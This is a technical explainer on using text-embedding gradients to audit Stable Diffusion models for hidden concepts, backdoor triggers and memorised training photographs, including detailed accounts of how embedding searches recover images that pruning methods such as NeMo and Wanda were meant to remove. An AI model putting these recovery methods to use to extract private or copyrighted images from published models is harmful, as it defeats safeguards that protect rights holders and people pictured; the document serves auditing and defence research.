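# Using text-embedding gradients to find hidden concepts and triggers in diffusion models

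## How a prompt reaches the image, and what a gradient can say about it

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step. Much of the research on such models uses Stable Diffusion, because its developers published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does. Many users retrain it on their own pictures and share the result. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of customised models on public sharing platforms in the tens of thousands.

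A hidden concept is visual content that a model has learned but that its documentation does not mention and ordinary prompts do not bring up. It may be a memorised training photograph, a character added later, or a subject that the developers tried to erase but did not fully remove. It may also belong to a backdoor, a response that somebody planted deliberately and meant to go unnoticed. A learned concept's trigger is the token or phrase that makes the model produce that concept, whether or not anyone planted the trigger. An auditor who wants to know what a model contains usually has no list of triggers to try.

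An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients instead of guessing prompts. The model converts the prompt into a set of numbers, and the picture depends smoothly on those numbers. The auditor chooses a loss, a single number that falls as the output gets closer to the suspected concept, and computes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the prompt's numbers. These derivatives make up the text-embedding gradient. If the search goes well, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to lower the loss leads to an input that produces the concept. Researchers call access to weights and gradients white-box access. Someone who can only submit prompts and look at the pictures has black-box access and cannot compute the gradient.

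Even when a search succeeds, the embedding it finds may not correspond to any words a person could type. The search may also have been strong enough to compose the image from the model's general abilities, in which case success does not show that the concept was already in the model. Both problems arise from how a prompt reaches the image.

### From the prompt to the picture

Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a notebook that breaks down the generation code, uses the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". We can follow the same prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.x (versions 1.1 to 1.5).

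A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its description receive similar vectors. The vocabulary has 49,408 entries and the input has 77 positions, according to Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation page. A start marker takes the first position and an end marker follows the last word, which leaves 75 positions for the prompt. The tokeniser fills any unused positions with copies of the end marker, so most of the 77 positions for the otter prompt hold padding.

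Each index then selects one row of a lookup table. This row is the token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is the same in every prompt. CLIP's text encoder, a transformer with 12 layers according to Keras' *clip tokenizer* page, combines information across the 77 token embeddings and outputs 77 new vectors. This output, the text embedding, consists of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. The vector at the position of "otter" in the text embedding also depends on "watercolor", unlike the token embedding of "otter". CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* states that the image network receives the whole sequence, not a one-vector summary. It also describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, so the developers trained only the image side, which had to work with the vectors that CLIP already produced.

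That image network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that first shrinks and then re-enlarges its input. It works on a latent, a smaller grid into which an autoencoder compresses the picture, rather than on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 latent with four numbers per cell. Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. At every step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and a sampling procedure removes part of it. After the last step (the notebook uses 30 steps), the autoencoder's decoder converts the latent into a picture.

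The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention. For each location in the image, a layer computes a query vector $q$ from the latent. From each vector $p_j$ of the text embedding it computes a key $p_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = p_j W_V$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The match between the query and a key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values:

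$$s_j=\frac{p_j W_K\cdot q}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad o=\sum_j a_j v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. A token's key determines which image locations attend to it, and its value determines what they get from it.

One more operation strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the text embedding $c$ and one with the embedding of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between them:

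$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)].$$

CompVis trained versions 1.3 and 1.4 with the text missing 10 per cent of the time so that the empty-prompt prediction would be reliable. The model card's example code sets the guidance scale $\eta$ to 7.5. For a fixed latent, this also multiplies the combined prediction's sensitivity to the text embedding by 7.5. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt matters much less in the late steps than in the early ones, so the sensitivity varies during generation.

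### The denoising loss

The U-Net learned to predict noise from examples. For a training picture with latent $z_0$, the procedure draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a time step $t$, and mixes picture and noise into $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The network sees the mixture and the text embedding and has to say what the noise was. The denoising loss is the squared error of its answer, averaged over many draws:

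$$L(\theta,c)=\mathbb E_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and keeps the captions fixed, but the same loss can be used to adjust the input $c$ and keep the weights fixed. The network is a chain of multiplications, additions and smooth functions, each differentiable in its inputs as well as its weights. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss backwards, can therefore compute $\partial L/\partial c$ as readily as $\partial L/\partial\theta$. A prompt search computes $\partial L/\partial c$ and updates only the input, $c \leftarrow c-\lambda\,\partial L/\partial c$, with a small step size $\lambda$. The search keeps the weights frozen, but the derivative still passes through them, so it depends on what the model learned.

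Freezing the weights also makes the result better evidence. If the search could change the weights, it would be fine-tuning the model and might add the concept the auditor was looking for. With frozen weights, whatever appears in the image comes from the original network and the input together, though it is harder to determine how much each contributed.

### What a small change in one vector does

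The cross-attention formula is simple enough to differentiate by hand. Suppose one vector of the text embedding, $p_k$, changes by a small amount $dp_k$ while the others stay as they are. The value of that token changes by $dp_k W_V$. Its score changes by $ds_k=(dp_k W_K\cdot q)/\sqrt d$. Because the weights must sum to one, a higher score for token $k$ takes attention from all the others, so that $da_k=a_k(1-a_k)\,ds_k$ and $da_j=-a_k a_j\,ds_k$ for every other token. Collecting the changes in $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$ gives

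$$do=a_k\left[\,dp_k W_V+\frac{dp_k W_K\cdot q}{\sqrt d}\,(v_k-o)\right].$$

The first term inside the bracket is the change in the content the token contributes, with its share of attention held fixed. The second term is the change in how much attention the token gets at this location, assuming its content stays the same. This change in attention moves the output towards or away from $v_k$, and the movement can be large only if $v_k$ differs from $o$, the mixture that the location already receives. The factor $a_k$ in front scales both terms.

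For example, suppose there are two tokens, and the query, keys and values are single numbers, with $q=1$ and $d=1$. Token 1 has key 2.197 (the natural logarithm of 9) and value 1, and token 2 has key 0 and value 5. The attention weights are then $a_1=0.9$ and $a_2=0.1$, and the output is $0.9\times1+0.1\times5=1.4$. Now suppose a change in token 2's embedding raises both its key and its value by 0.1. The content term contributes $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, and the attention term contributes $0.1\times0.1\times(5-1.4)=0.036$, so the formula gives a rise of 0.046. The actual rise is 0.048; the formula is slightly off because it is a linear approximation. Most of the rise comes from the attention term, even though token 2 started with only a tenth of the attention.

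The same change to token 1 gives $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ from content and $0.9\times0.1\times(1-1.4)=-0.036$ from attention. The two attention terms cancel because raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

If token 2 starts with a weight of 0.001, the output is 1.004, and the same change in the token's embedding moves the output by only 0.0005, about a ninetieth of the earlier effect. Any gradient search has this weakness. The gradient is small at a position that currently gets little attention weight from the image network, even if a very different vector there would get full attention and change the picture completely. A trigger may well behave this way. A small gradient at one starting point is therefore poor evidence that no trigger exists, so searches commonly need several starting points.

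In a real model, the gradient of the loss sums such contributions over all image locations and cross-attention layers. If the search changes a token embedding instead of the encoder's output, the gradient also sums over token positions, because the encoder spreads the change to later ones. A token that receives little attention itself can therefore still affect the image through the vectors that follow it.

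### Textual Inversion

The technique of searching for inputs in this way did not begin as an auditing tool. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted to let users generate pictures of their own belongings, such as a particular toy or mug, without retraining the model. Their method, Textual Inversion, adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and learns a token embedding for it from three to five photographs:

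$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb E_{z_0,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The prompt $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "A photo of" followed by the placeholder, and $c_\theta$ is the text encoder. Optimisation changes only the placeholder's vector. Gal and colleagues started it from the embedding of a rough description ("cat", "sculpture") and ran 5,000 steps on two GPUs. The learned vector works in new sentences, so a user can ask for the object on a beach or as an oil painting. They used the latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues, which predates Stable Diffusion and has 1.4 billion parameters and a BERT text encoder. The same procedure applies to Stable Diffusion without change.

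For comparison, crowd workers were asked to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, giving ten captions per concept. Images generated from the captions captured the most prominent features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. Images generated from the learned vector were closer to the original. A single vector can therefore carry visual detail that people do not manage to put into 30 words, which suggests that a vector found by optimisation need not have a good translation into language.

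More troubling for an auditor, Textual Inversion found vectors for users' own objects, such as the mug, which were presumably not in the model's training data. This works because a large model can combine shapes, materials and colours it has learned to depict objects it was not trained on. An auditor who recovers a suspected hidden concept this way therefore has to run a negative control, repeating the search for a comparable concept that the model is known not to have learned, and show that the search does worse there.

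### Three places to search

A search can modify the encoder's output, the token embeddings that go into the encoder, or the tokens themselves. This choice determines how constrained the search is and how to interpret its result.

A search at the encoder's output can change all 59,136 numbers freely, which gives it the most power but the weakest connection to language. The number of token sequences is finite, while the space of possible text embeddings is continuous, so an optimised point will almost never exactly match the embedding of a real prompt. The encoder also imposes constraints that the optimiser does not enforce. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes CLIP's causal mask, which makes each position depend only on itself and earlier positions. The first position always holds the start marker, so its output vector is the same for every prompt.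 A search that changes this vector produces an embedding that no prompt can produce, whatever the values of the other 76 vectors. Similarly, two prompts that both begin "A watercolor painting" must have the same vectors for those words whatever comes afterwards, but free optimisation can change those vectors too.

The padding adds another constraint. CLIP does not mask it out, so the vectors at the padded positions depend on the words before them. It is less certain that they hold anything the image network can use. *Uncovering the Text Embedding* finds that they contain information from the prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) compared several models by generating pictures from the padding alone. It found recognisable content mainly where the developers had trained the text encoder for image generation, and little where they had left it frozen, as in Stable Diffusion. This disagreement hardly matters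 for reachability, because a real prompt fixes the padding vectors along with the rest, while an optimiser can set them independently and store information in dozens of extra positions.

An unreachable point may still be useful, because a prompt close to it might have nearly the same effect. In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, Deckers, Peters and Potthast observed that small changes to the embedding of an ordinary prompt lead to small changes in the picture, in content and style as well as in pixel values. But when they interpolated between two text embeddings and the norm (the length of the vector) left a certain range, Stable Diffusion produced corrupted pictures, so not every matrix of the right shape works as a text embedding. They describe this smoothness for ordinary prompts, and it may fail at points that an optimiser has singled out. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image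 Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) looked for embeddings at which a model gives nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise. Replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens (projection) destroyed much of the effect, which the paper attributes to the effective regions being extremely narrow.

Some methods constrain the search to stay near a real prompt. *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the optimised embedding within a distance $\rho$ of the original to preserve its meaning. In an audit, this constraint would limit artificial solutions but miss concepts far from the starting prompt. The method also computes a different embedding for each denoising step, which no fixed prompt could imitate.

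A search over token embeddings, as in Textual Inversion, avoids part of the problem, because the encoder computes the text embedding from them and so gives it the right causal structure. But the token vectors need not match any row of the lookup table. A prompt made of such free vectors is called a soft prompt, and one made of real tokens is called a hard prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) writes the constraint on a hard prompt as $\hat c\in E(\mathcal V)^n$, meaning that each of the $n$ vectors must be an entry of the embedding table. Hard prompts show what any user could make the network produce, while soft prompts require white-box access.

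Tokens have no gradient, because each is a whole-number index and there are no values between one index and the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, get around this by giving every candidate word an adjustable probability and feeding the encoder a weighted mixture of the embeddings, which is differentiable with respect to the probabilities. This mixture is also a soft prompt until the search settles on one word per position.

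Trying every token sequence is feasible only for the shortest triggers. There are 49,408 single tokens, about 2.4 billion ordered pairs and about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ triples. At one picture per second, the single tokens would take under 14 hours, the pairs about 77 years and the triples nearly four million years. Filling all 75 free positions allows about 10³⁵² sequences. One picture per candidate could also miss a trigger that works only from some starting noise. Wang and colleagues reduce the search space by allowing only words related to the user's prompt, synonyms in one application and antonyms in another. This is sensible for improving a prompt but of doubtful use against a backdoor, because the attacker can choose an unrelated string.

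### Three audit questions

The loss that the search can use depends on what the auditor already knows. The search is easiest when the auditor has example images, such as a photographer who suspects that a model memorised her work, or a studio with pictures of its own character. The denoising loss then applies directly, with the examples as $z_0$. Each step needs only one noisy latent and one forward and one backward pass through the U-Net, because the search never has to generate a finished picture.

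Example images also give a workable definition of success. Yuan and colleagues count a concept as present if the model can generate recognisable outputs that match a small set of reference examples. This is reasonable for their audit, which does not optimise prompts, but too generous when combined with an unrestricted search. By that standard, the users' mugs and toys were present in the model that Gal and colleagues used. An auditor who uses gradients therefore has to state what kind of input counts and how the search performs on absent concepts.

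An auditor may instead have only a name for the concept. There is then no $z_0$ to add noise to, and the loss has to judge what the model generates. Wang and colleagues score the finished picture with CLIP, by its agreement with a text. Deckers and colleagues had formulated the general scheme for any differentiable measure $m$ of an image. Starting from the embedding of an ordinary prompt, they pass the gradient back from the picture to the text embedding and solve

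$$C^*=\arg\min_C\, m(\mathrm{LDM}(C)),$$

where $\mathrm{LDM}$ stands for the whole generation process and the weights stay frozen.

Deckers and colleagues optimised the embedding of one prompt to raise an aesthetic score, given by a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. They used a single random seed, which fixes the starting noise. When they tried the intermediate embeddings on 65 different seeds, the average score rose there too, so the improvement was not limited to one noise pattern. With simpler measures of blur and sharpness, optimising for too long produced artefacts, and they suspect that the embedding had left the region on which Stable Diffusion was trained. They also tried to encode the content of a particular picture in the embedding, so that any seed would reproduce it. The search found the general direction but lacked precision, especially for complex prompts. For an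 auditor, this means that a text embedding can absorb at least rough information about a target that the original prompt did not contain.

A loss on the finished picture also takes a lot of memory to differentiate, because the gradient must pass back through every denoising step. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1 would need about 750 gigabytes. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them saves memory but takes more time. Wang and colleagues instead run the first part of the generation without recording gradients, record them for only $K$ steps, and then estimate the final picture in closed form from the latent reached so far. The resources needed for backpropagation then depend on $K$ rather than on the total number of steps.

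The scoring model adds its own errors. Yuan and colleagues point out that classifiers and CLIP-based detectors were trained mostly on natural photographs and do poorly on synthetic images, especially the odd ones that a prompt search tends to produce. A name also helps only if the scoring model has learned to recognise it. CLIP can recognise a famous actor, but a private individual's name gives the search almost no guidance.

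In the third situation the auditor does not know what is hidden, so there is no target and the loss must reward some symptom instead. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* uses one such symptom, near-identical images from different seeds, but does so to identify a model. *Beyond the Prompt* starts from images that contain more than the visible prompt accounts for. It appends unknown tokens $\hat c$ to the known prompt $x$ and searches for those that maximise the average CLIP similarity between the extended text and the images. This search needs no gradient. It interpolates between token embeddings and returns to real tokens each time it scores a candidate. Here the auditor has images showing the unexplained content but does not know its name. Without such images, the auditor can only search for a general symptom, and anything the search finds will need a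 separate explanation, since a model can also produce repetitive images for harmless reasons.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most published experiments on hidden concepts use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where one text encoder feeds one U-Net through cross-attention. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and made the U-Net three times as large. In SDXL, the vector for each text position combines the outputs of both encoders and has 2,048 numbers, up from 768. An unconstrained search over embeddings can adjust the two parts separately, but a real prompt must produce both from the same words, so the region of embedding space that no prompt can reach is even larger.

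Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which text and image vectors pass through the same attention layers and both change from layer to layer. The derivative above assumes that $p_k$ is the same vector in every layer, but in these models $p_k$ is the original vector only at the input to the first layer. Backpropagation can still compute the gradient through the later layers, so the auditor can run the same search. However, the results on version 1.5 do not establish how often the search succeeds or gives a false positive on joint-attention models.

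## Memorised training images: searching the embedding space directly

Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies some of its training photographs almost exactly when given their training captions. These images suit a gradient search because the auditor has the target picture. Researchers have also published a list of 500 captions that make the model copy all or part of an image, so a search can start from known cases.

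In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) used this list to examine two methods for removing memorised images. Both methods prune the model, deleting a small share of its weights so that the caption no longer produces the photograph. Pruning may remove the photograph from the model, or it may only break the photograph's link to the caption. To find out which, the researchers searched for a different text embedding that still makes the pruned model produce the photograph.

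### Two ways of pruning a memorised image

The first method is NeMo, which Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding NeMo*. It works on the value layers of cross-attention (the matrices $W_V$). NeMo flags neurons whose activation under a memorised caption is far outside the usual range, tests how much each one contributes to the copying, and switches off those that matter. Switching off one neuron sets one component of every token's value vector to zero. For images that the model copies whole, NeMo finds the neurons in 14.2 seconds on average. But *Finding NeMo* reports that for some captions, memorisation was spread over many neurons in several layers, and switching off a substantial number of them did not stop the copying.

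The second method, from *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), adapts Wanda, a pruning rule that other researchers developed for language models. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of the activations that reach it. The method deletes a weight if its score under memorised captions is among the highest and exceeds its score under an empty prompt. In the tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, the method used all 500 captions together and removed the top 1 per cent of weights in one feed-forward layer of each transformer block.

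### Searching the pruned model

The search starts from the text embedding of the memorised caption and changes all 59,136 numbers freely. With $\theta'$ for the pruned weights and $z_t$ for a noisy version of the photograph's latent, each step is

$$c^{(i+1)}=c^{(i)}-\lambda\,\nabla_{c}\,\bigl\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c^{(i)})\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each optimisation step draws new noise $\epsilon$ and a new time step $t$. With a single fixed draw, the embedding could adapt to one noisy picture and fail on all others. Redrawing both favours an embedding that leads to the photograph from any starting noise and works at every stage of generation. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran 50 optimisation steps with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate $\lambda$ of 0.1.

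The formula shows plain gradient descent, but the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size. Adam's first step moves every number in the embedding by about 0.1, whatever the size of its gradient. Over 59,136 numbers, that is a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{59{,}136}\approx24$. Kowalczuk and colleagues computed the embeddings of 400,000 ordinary captions and found norms of about 250, so the first step is about a tenth as long as a typical embedding. The 50-step limit therefore also limits how far the search can travel, and a different learning rate would change that distance.

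To decide whether a generated picture is a copy, they use SSCD, a neural network trained for copy detection. It turns each picture into a vector $f(x)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the generated picture and the training photograph. A score above 0.7 counts as a copy. For each of $N$ photographs $x_i$ they generate ten pictures $\hat x_{i,k}$ from different seeds, and the memorisation rate is the share of photographs with at least one copy among the ten:

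$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_{k\le 10}\cos\bigl(f(x_i),f(\hat x_{i,k})\bigr)>0.7\Bigr].$$

The 112 captions that make the model copy a whole image gave a memorisation rate of 0.98 before pruning. NeMo reduced the rate to 0.20 and Wanda reduced it to 0.00. Searching the embedding space then raised it to 0.99 for the NeMo-pruned model and 0.72 for the Wanda-pruned model. The other 388 captions make the model reproduce only part of an image, such as the background or one object, which researchers call template memorisation.

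The results for template memorisation are weaker and harder to interpret, because SSCD compares whole pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore compared foreground and background separately as well. In the foreground, the search raised the memorisation rate from 0.00 to 0.35 after NeMo and to 0.24 after Wanda, compared with 0.07 for photographs that the model had not memorised.

The experiment also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, for which Kowalczuk and colleagues could confirm only 32 memorised images. There the search raised the rate from 0.06 to 1.00 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 after Wanda.

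### How many steps the search may take

Like Textual Inversion, this search can produce pictures the model never memorised. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed this with 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. After 1,000 steps, the search reproduced all 100 with scores above 0.7, and the copies looked almost perfect. This is unsurprising, since the search adjusts 59,136 numbers and the picture's latent has only 16,384. If the auditor allows enough steps, a successful search is therefore no evidence that the model memorised the image.

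The evidence is how quickly the search succeeds. The table gives the memorisation rates from Kowalczuk and colleagues' comparison of step counts, where each search started from the image's own caption. The first row gives the rates for the captions before any search.

| Steps | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after Wanda | Not memorised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
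| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The evidence is very strong for NeMo, where a single step recovers most of the images and none of the controls. Recovering half of the images from the Wanda-pruned model takes about 25 steps, so Wanda seems to damage the stored images more, though the gap between them and the controls is still wide at 50 steps.

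Some of these numbers differ slightly from the paper's main results. The rate for Wanda is 0.72 in the main table and 0.73 here, a difference of about one image in 112. The main table also gives the control rate at 50 steps as 0.00, while the text and the comparison of step counts give 0.02. The second difference matters more for an audit, because most of the images an auditor tests may not be memorised. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 photographs, 100 of them memorised, on a Wanda-pruned model. With rates of 0.73 and 0.02, the search finds 73 of the memorised photographs and wrongly reports 198 others. If the control rate were exactly zero, it would wrongly report none. At 150 steps, the search finds 91 but wrongly reports 2,475.

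Kowalczuk and colleagues also write that false positives begin only after 500 steps. This seems to conflict with the rate of 0.25 at 150 steps, but the two statements use different measures. The average score for non-memorised images at 150 steps is 0.65, still below the threshold, but an image counts towards the memorisation rate if just one of ten pictures is a copy. An auditor who judges an image by the best of ten pictures therefore has to use the false-positive rate calculated in the same way.

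A more demanding control used pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from COCO captions, so the model could produce them but had not memorised them. The search needed about 200 steps to reproduce these pictures reliably, compared with a few for images that the model copies whole and about 500 for ordinary COCO photographs. Search speed therefore distinguishes memorised images even from other images that the model can generate.

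The non-memorised images appear to have been tested only on the original model, since the table lists that model's image quality for them. This gap in the design should not weaken the positive results, because pruning probably makes arbitrary pictures harder to reproduce. But when a search fails on a heavily altered model, the auditor also needs to know whether the same search could still produce a non-memorised picture on that model.

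Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried to prevent false positives by limiting the norm of the embedding. Reproducing a non-memorised photograph had raised the norm far above that of ordinary captions, while for memorised images it stayed low. By optimising real tokens, they found prompts with norms between 220 and 280. When they capped the norm at 280, the search still reproduced non-memorised photographs but needed 2,000 steps. With a cap of 220, it needed 10,000 steps, while memorised images still appeared after 50, even in pruned models. Capping the norm therefore increases the difference in steps between memorised and non-memorised images but does not rule out false positives. It also does not ensure that a prompt could produce the embedding.

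### What the successful embeddings have in common

The search does not seem to recover a hidden caption, because successful embeddings for the same photograph do not lie close together. Kowalczuk and colleagues started 100 searches for one photograph from random Gaussian vectors, and all 100 succeeded within 50 steps. Another 100 searches, starting from the embeddings of unrelated captions, also succeeded. The final embeddings mostly stayed near their starting points and were on average further apart than the starting points.

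Random vectors are not very extreme starting points, since a Gaussian vector with 59,136 components has a norm of about $\sqrt{59{,}136}\approx243$, close to the 250 of real captions. Over the whole set of fully copied images, random starts gave almost the same rates at 50 steps as the original captions, 0.99 after NeMo and 0.78 after Wanda. However, random starts did not succeed against NeMo in a single step, which suggests that the original caption had left the search very close to a working embedding. The results for random starts do not include non-memorised images, so the false-positive rate measured from caption starts may not apply exactly to random ones.

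Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that these embeddings have no relation to natural prompts. After pruning, a search over real tokens with an existing attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, reproduced none of the images. Someone who can only type prompts might therefore be unable to extract a photograph that someone with the weights can recover in seconds. Whether pruning counts as adequate removal depends on who will have the weights, and anyone can run the embedding search on a published model.

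The wide spread of working embeddings is also relevant to why pruning fails. NeMo and Wanda are both based on the assumption that a memorised image depends on a small set of weights, which they identify from activations. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with 100 embeddings that produce the same photograph and the captions of 100 different memorised images. Within each set, they measured the distance between activations at the first denoising step, keeping the starting noise fixed. The activations differed about as much among embeddings for the same photograph as among captions for different ones.

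This result follows partly from how the layers that NeMo uses work. A value layer is a linear function of the text embedding, so embeddings that are far apart will usually give activations that are far apart, even when they produce the same image. The measurements in Wanda's feed-forward layers are more informative because those layers come after attention. The activations there for the same photograph were slightly more alike but still varied substantially.

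Kowalczuk and colleagues then compared the weights that each method would delete for different embeddings of the same photograph. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected for both of two embeddings, divided by the number selected for either. Wanda's overlap stayed below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons, and above 0.8 in the other six. But in three of those six it selected no weights, which counts as perfect agreement under this measure.

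Repeated pruning gives more direct evidence. After each round of NeMo, Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for new embeddings and pruned the neurons that those embeddings activated. After five rounds, the search still recovered 99 per cent of the images. Heavier pruning with Wanda did work, but it reduced image quality. Deleting 5 per cent of the weights instead of 1 per cent reduced the rate after a 50-step search to 0.08, and deleting 10 per cent reduced it to 0.01. As pruning increased, the FID, which measures the difference between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 16.9 to 25.5 and then 37.3. Images generated from paraphrases of the memorised captions also got worse, so the pruning had also removed ordinary content that the photographs contained.

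### Training the images out

Since every memorised image has many possible triggers, Kowalczuk and colleagues used the search itself to remove the images. They first generated substitutes from the memorised captions with a NeMo-pruned model. These substitutes show similar content without copying the photograph. The search then finds embeddings that produce the original, starting from the caption in one epoch (a pass through the images) and from random vectors in the next. Training adjusts all of the model's weights so that these embeddings lead to the substitutes:

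$$L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,t,c_{\mathrm{adv}})\rVert_2^2+L_{\mathrm{DM}} .$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is a noisy substitute, $c_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is an embedding that the search found, and $L_{\mathrm{DM}}$ is the usual denoising loss on other captioned pictures. This second term keeps the model useful. Without it, the FID rose to 31 after five epochs.

Five epochs took about two and a half hours on one A100 GPU for the 112 images. Afterwards, a 50-step search recovered 2 per cent of them, and the FID was 13.6, slightly better than the original 14.4. The text mentions a single surviving image, but 2 per cent of 112 is about two. The same search recovered 39 per cent of the images after SISS, a method for unlearning individual training images, and almost all of them after two methods designed to erase whole concepts. Training only a low-rank set of weight changes (LoRA) instead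 of all the weights did not remove the images even after 50 epochs.

The method's success depends on the strength of the test. A 100-step search from random starts recovered 29 per cent of the images from the model trained against 50-step embeddings, well above the 8 per cent of non-memorised images that a 100-step search reproduced from their captions in the original model. When Kowalczuk and colleagues trained against 100-step embeddings instead, the same test recovered 5 per cent. Developers who use this method should therefore train against a search at least as strong as the one they expect an auditor to use, and then test with a stronger one.

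### Searching without a target image

An auditor without the photograph needs a loss that rewards some symptom of memorisation instead. The activations that NeMo uses are a natural candidate. In an informal one-day experiment, one person turned them into a loss, using the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each neuron's activation $a_k$ on ordinary data:

$$L=-\operatorname{Var}_k(z_k),\qquad z_k=\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

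Minimising this loss makes a few neurons spike while the others stay near normal. The search started from "A man smiling" and produced a picture with no recognisable man. A penalty for moving away from the starting embedding made the pictures more realistic, but they still showed nothing identifiable. Many meaningless inputs can also make neurons spike, so minimising the loss does not specifically find memorised images.

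The search did better when it started near a known answer. One memorised caption is about the first trailer for a documentary on the comedian Chris Farley. The documentary's title alone did not produce the memorised picture, but a search starting from the title did, with more than one seed. The author estimates a 30- to 40-fold speed-up over random prompts, assuming that the search works half the time and that random sampling would complete the caption less than 1 per cent of the time, and allowing for the extra compute that gradient steps need. Neither probability was measured, and the experiment covered essentially one example. The title also contained the caption's most distinctive words, which an auditor without a list of captions would not have.

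The same method partly worked against NeMo. The author judged that, with the full caption, the search improved the result from about one seed in five to two and a half in five. The shortened caption gave an almost exact copy with NeMo switched on, but NeMo's threshold had not flagged that caption as memorised, so this was more a failure of detection than evidence that the search can undo pruning.

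Success is also hard to recognise without a target. Memorised images look nearly the same whatever the starting noise, but optimising an embedding can also produce this sameness for images that were not memorised. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that, for non-memorised photographs, the average similarity between pictures from different seeds rose from 0.35 to 0.88 after 150 steps towards a target. Their search aimed at a particular photograph, so the activation loss may behave differently, but an auditor would still need a separate negative control before using sameness across seeds to identify a memorised image.

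### Turning difficulty into a score

Running the optimiser for a fixed number of steps gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on its settings. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the image to appear and measures how much the starting noise has to be restricted to produce it. A model that produces the image from any noise has memorised it heavily, and memorisation is weaker when only a narrow range of noise works.

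Their measure, InvMM, describes the noise by a Gaussian distribution $q$ with an adjustable mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each component. Among the distributions from which every draw reproduces the image, it looks for the one closest to the standard Gaussian that the model normally uses:

$$\mathrm{InvMM}=\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)=\min_q\tfrac12\sum_i\bigl(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\bigr).$$

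The KL divergence is zero when $q$ is the standard Gaussian and grows as $q$ moves away from it. For one component with mean zero, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 adds about 0.32. A low total therefore means strong memorisation.

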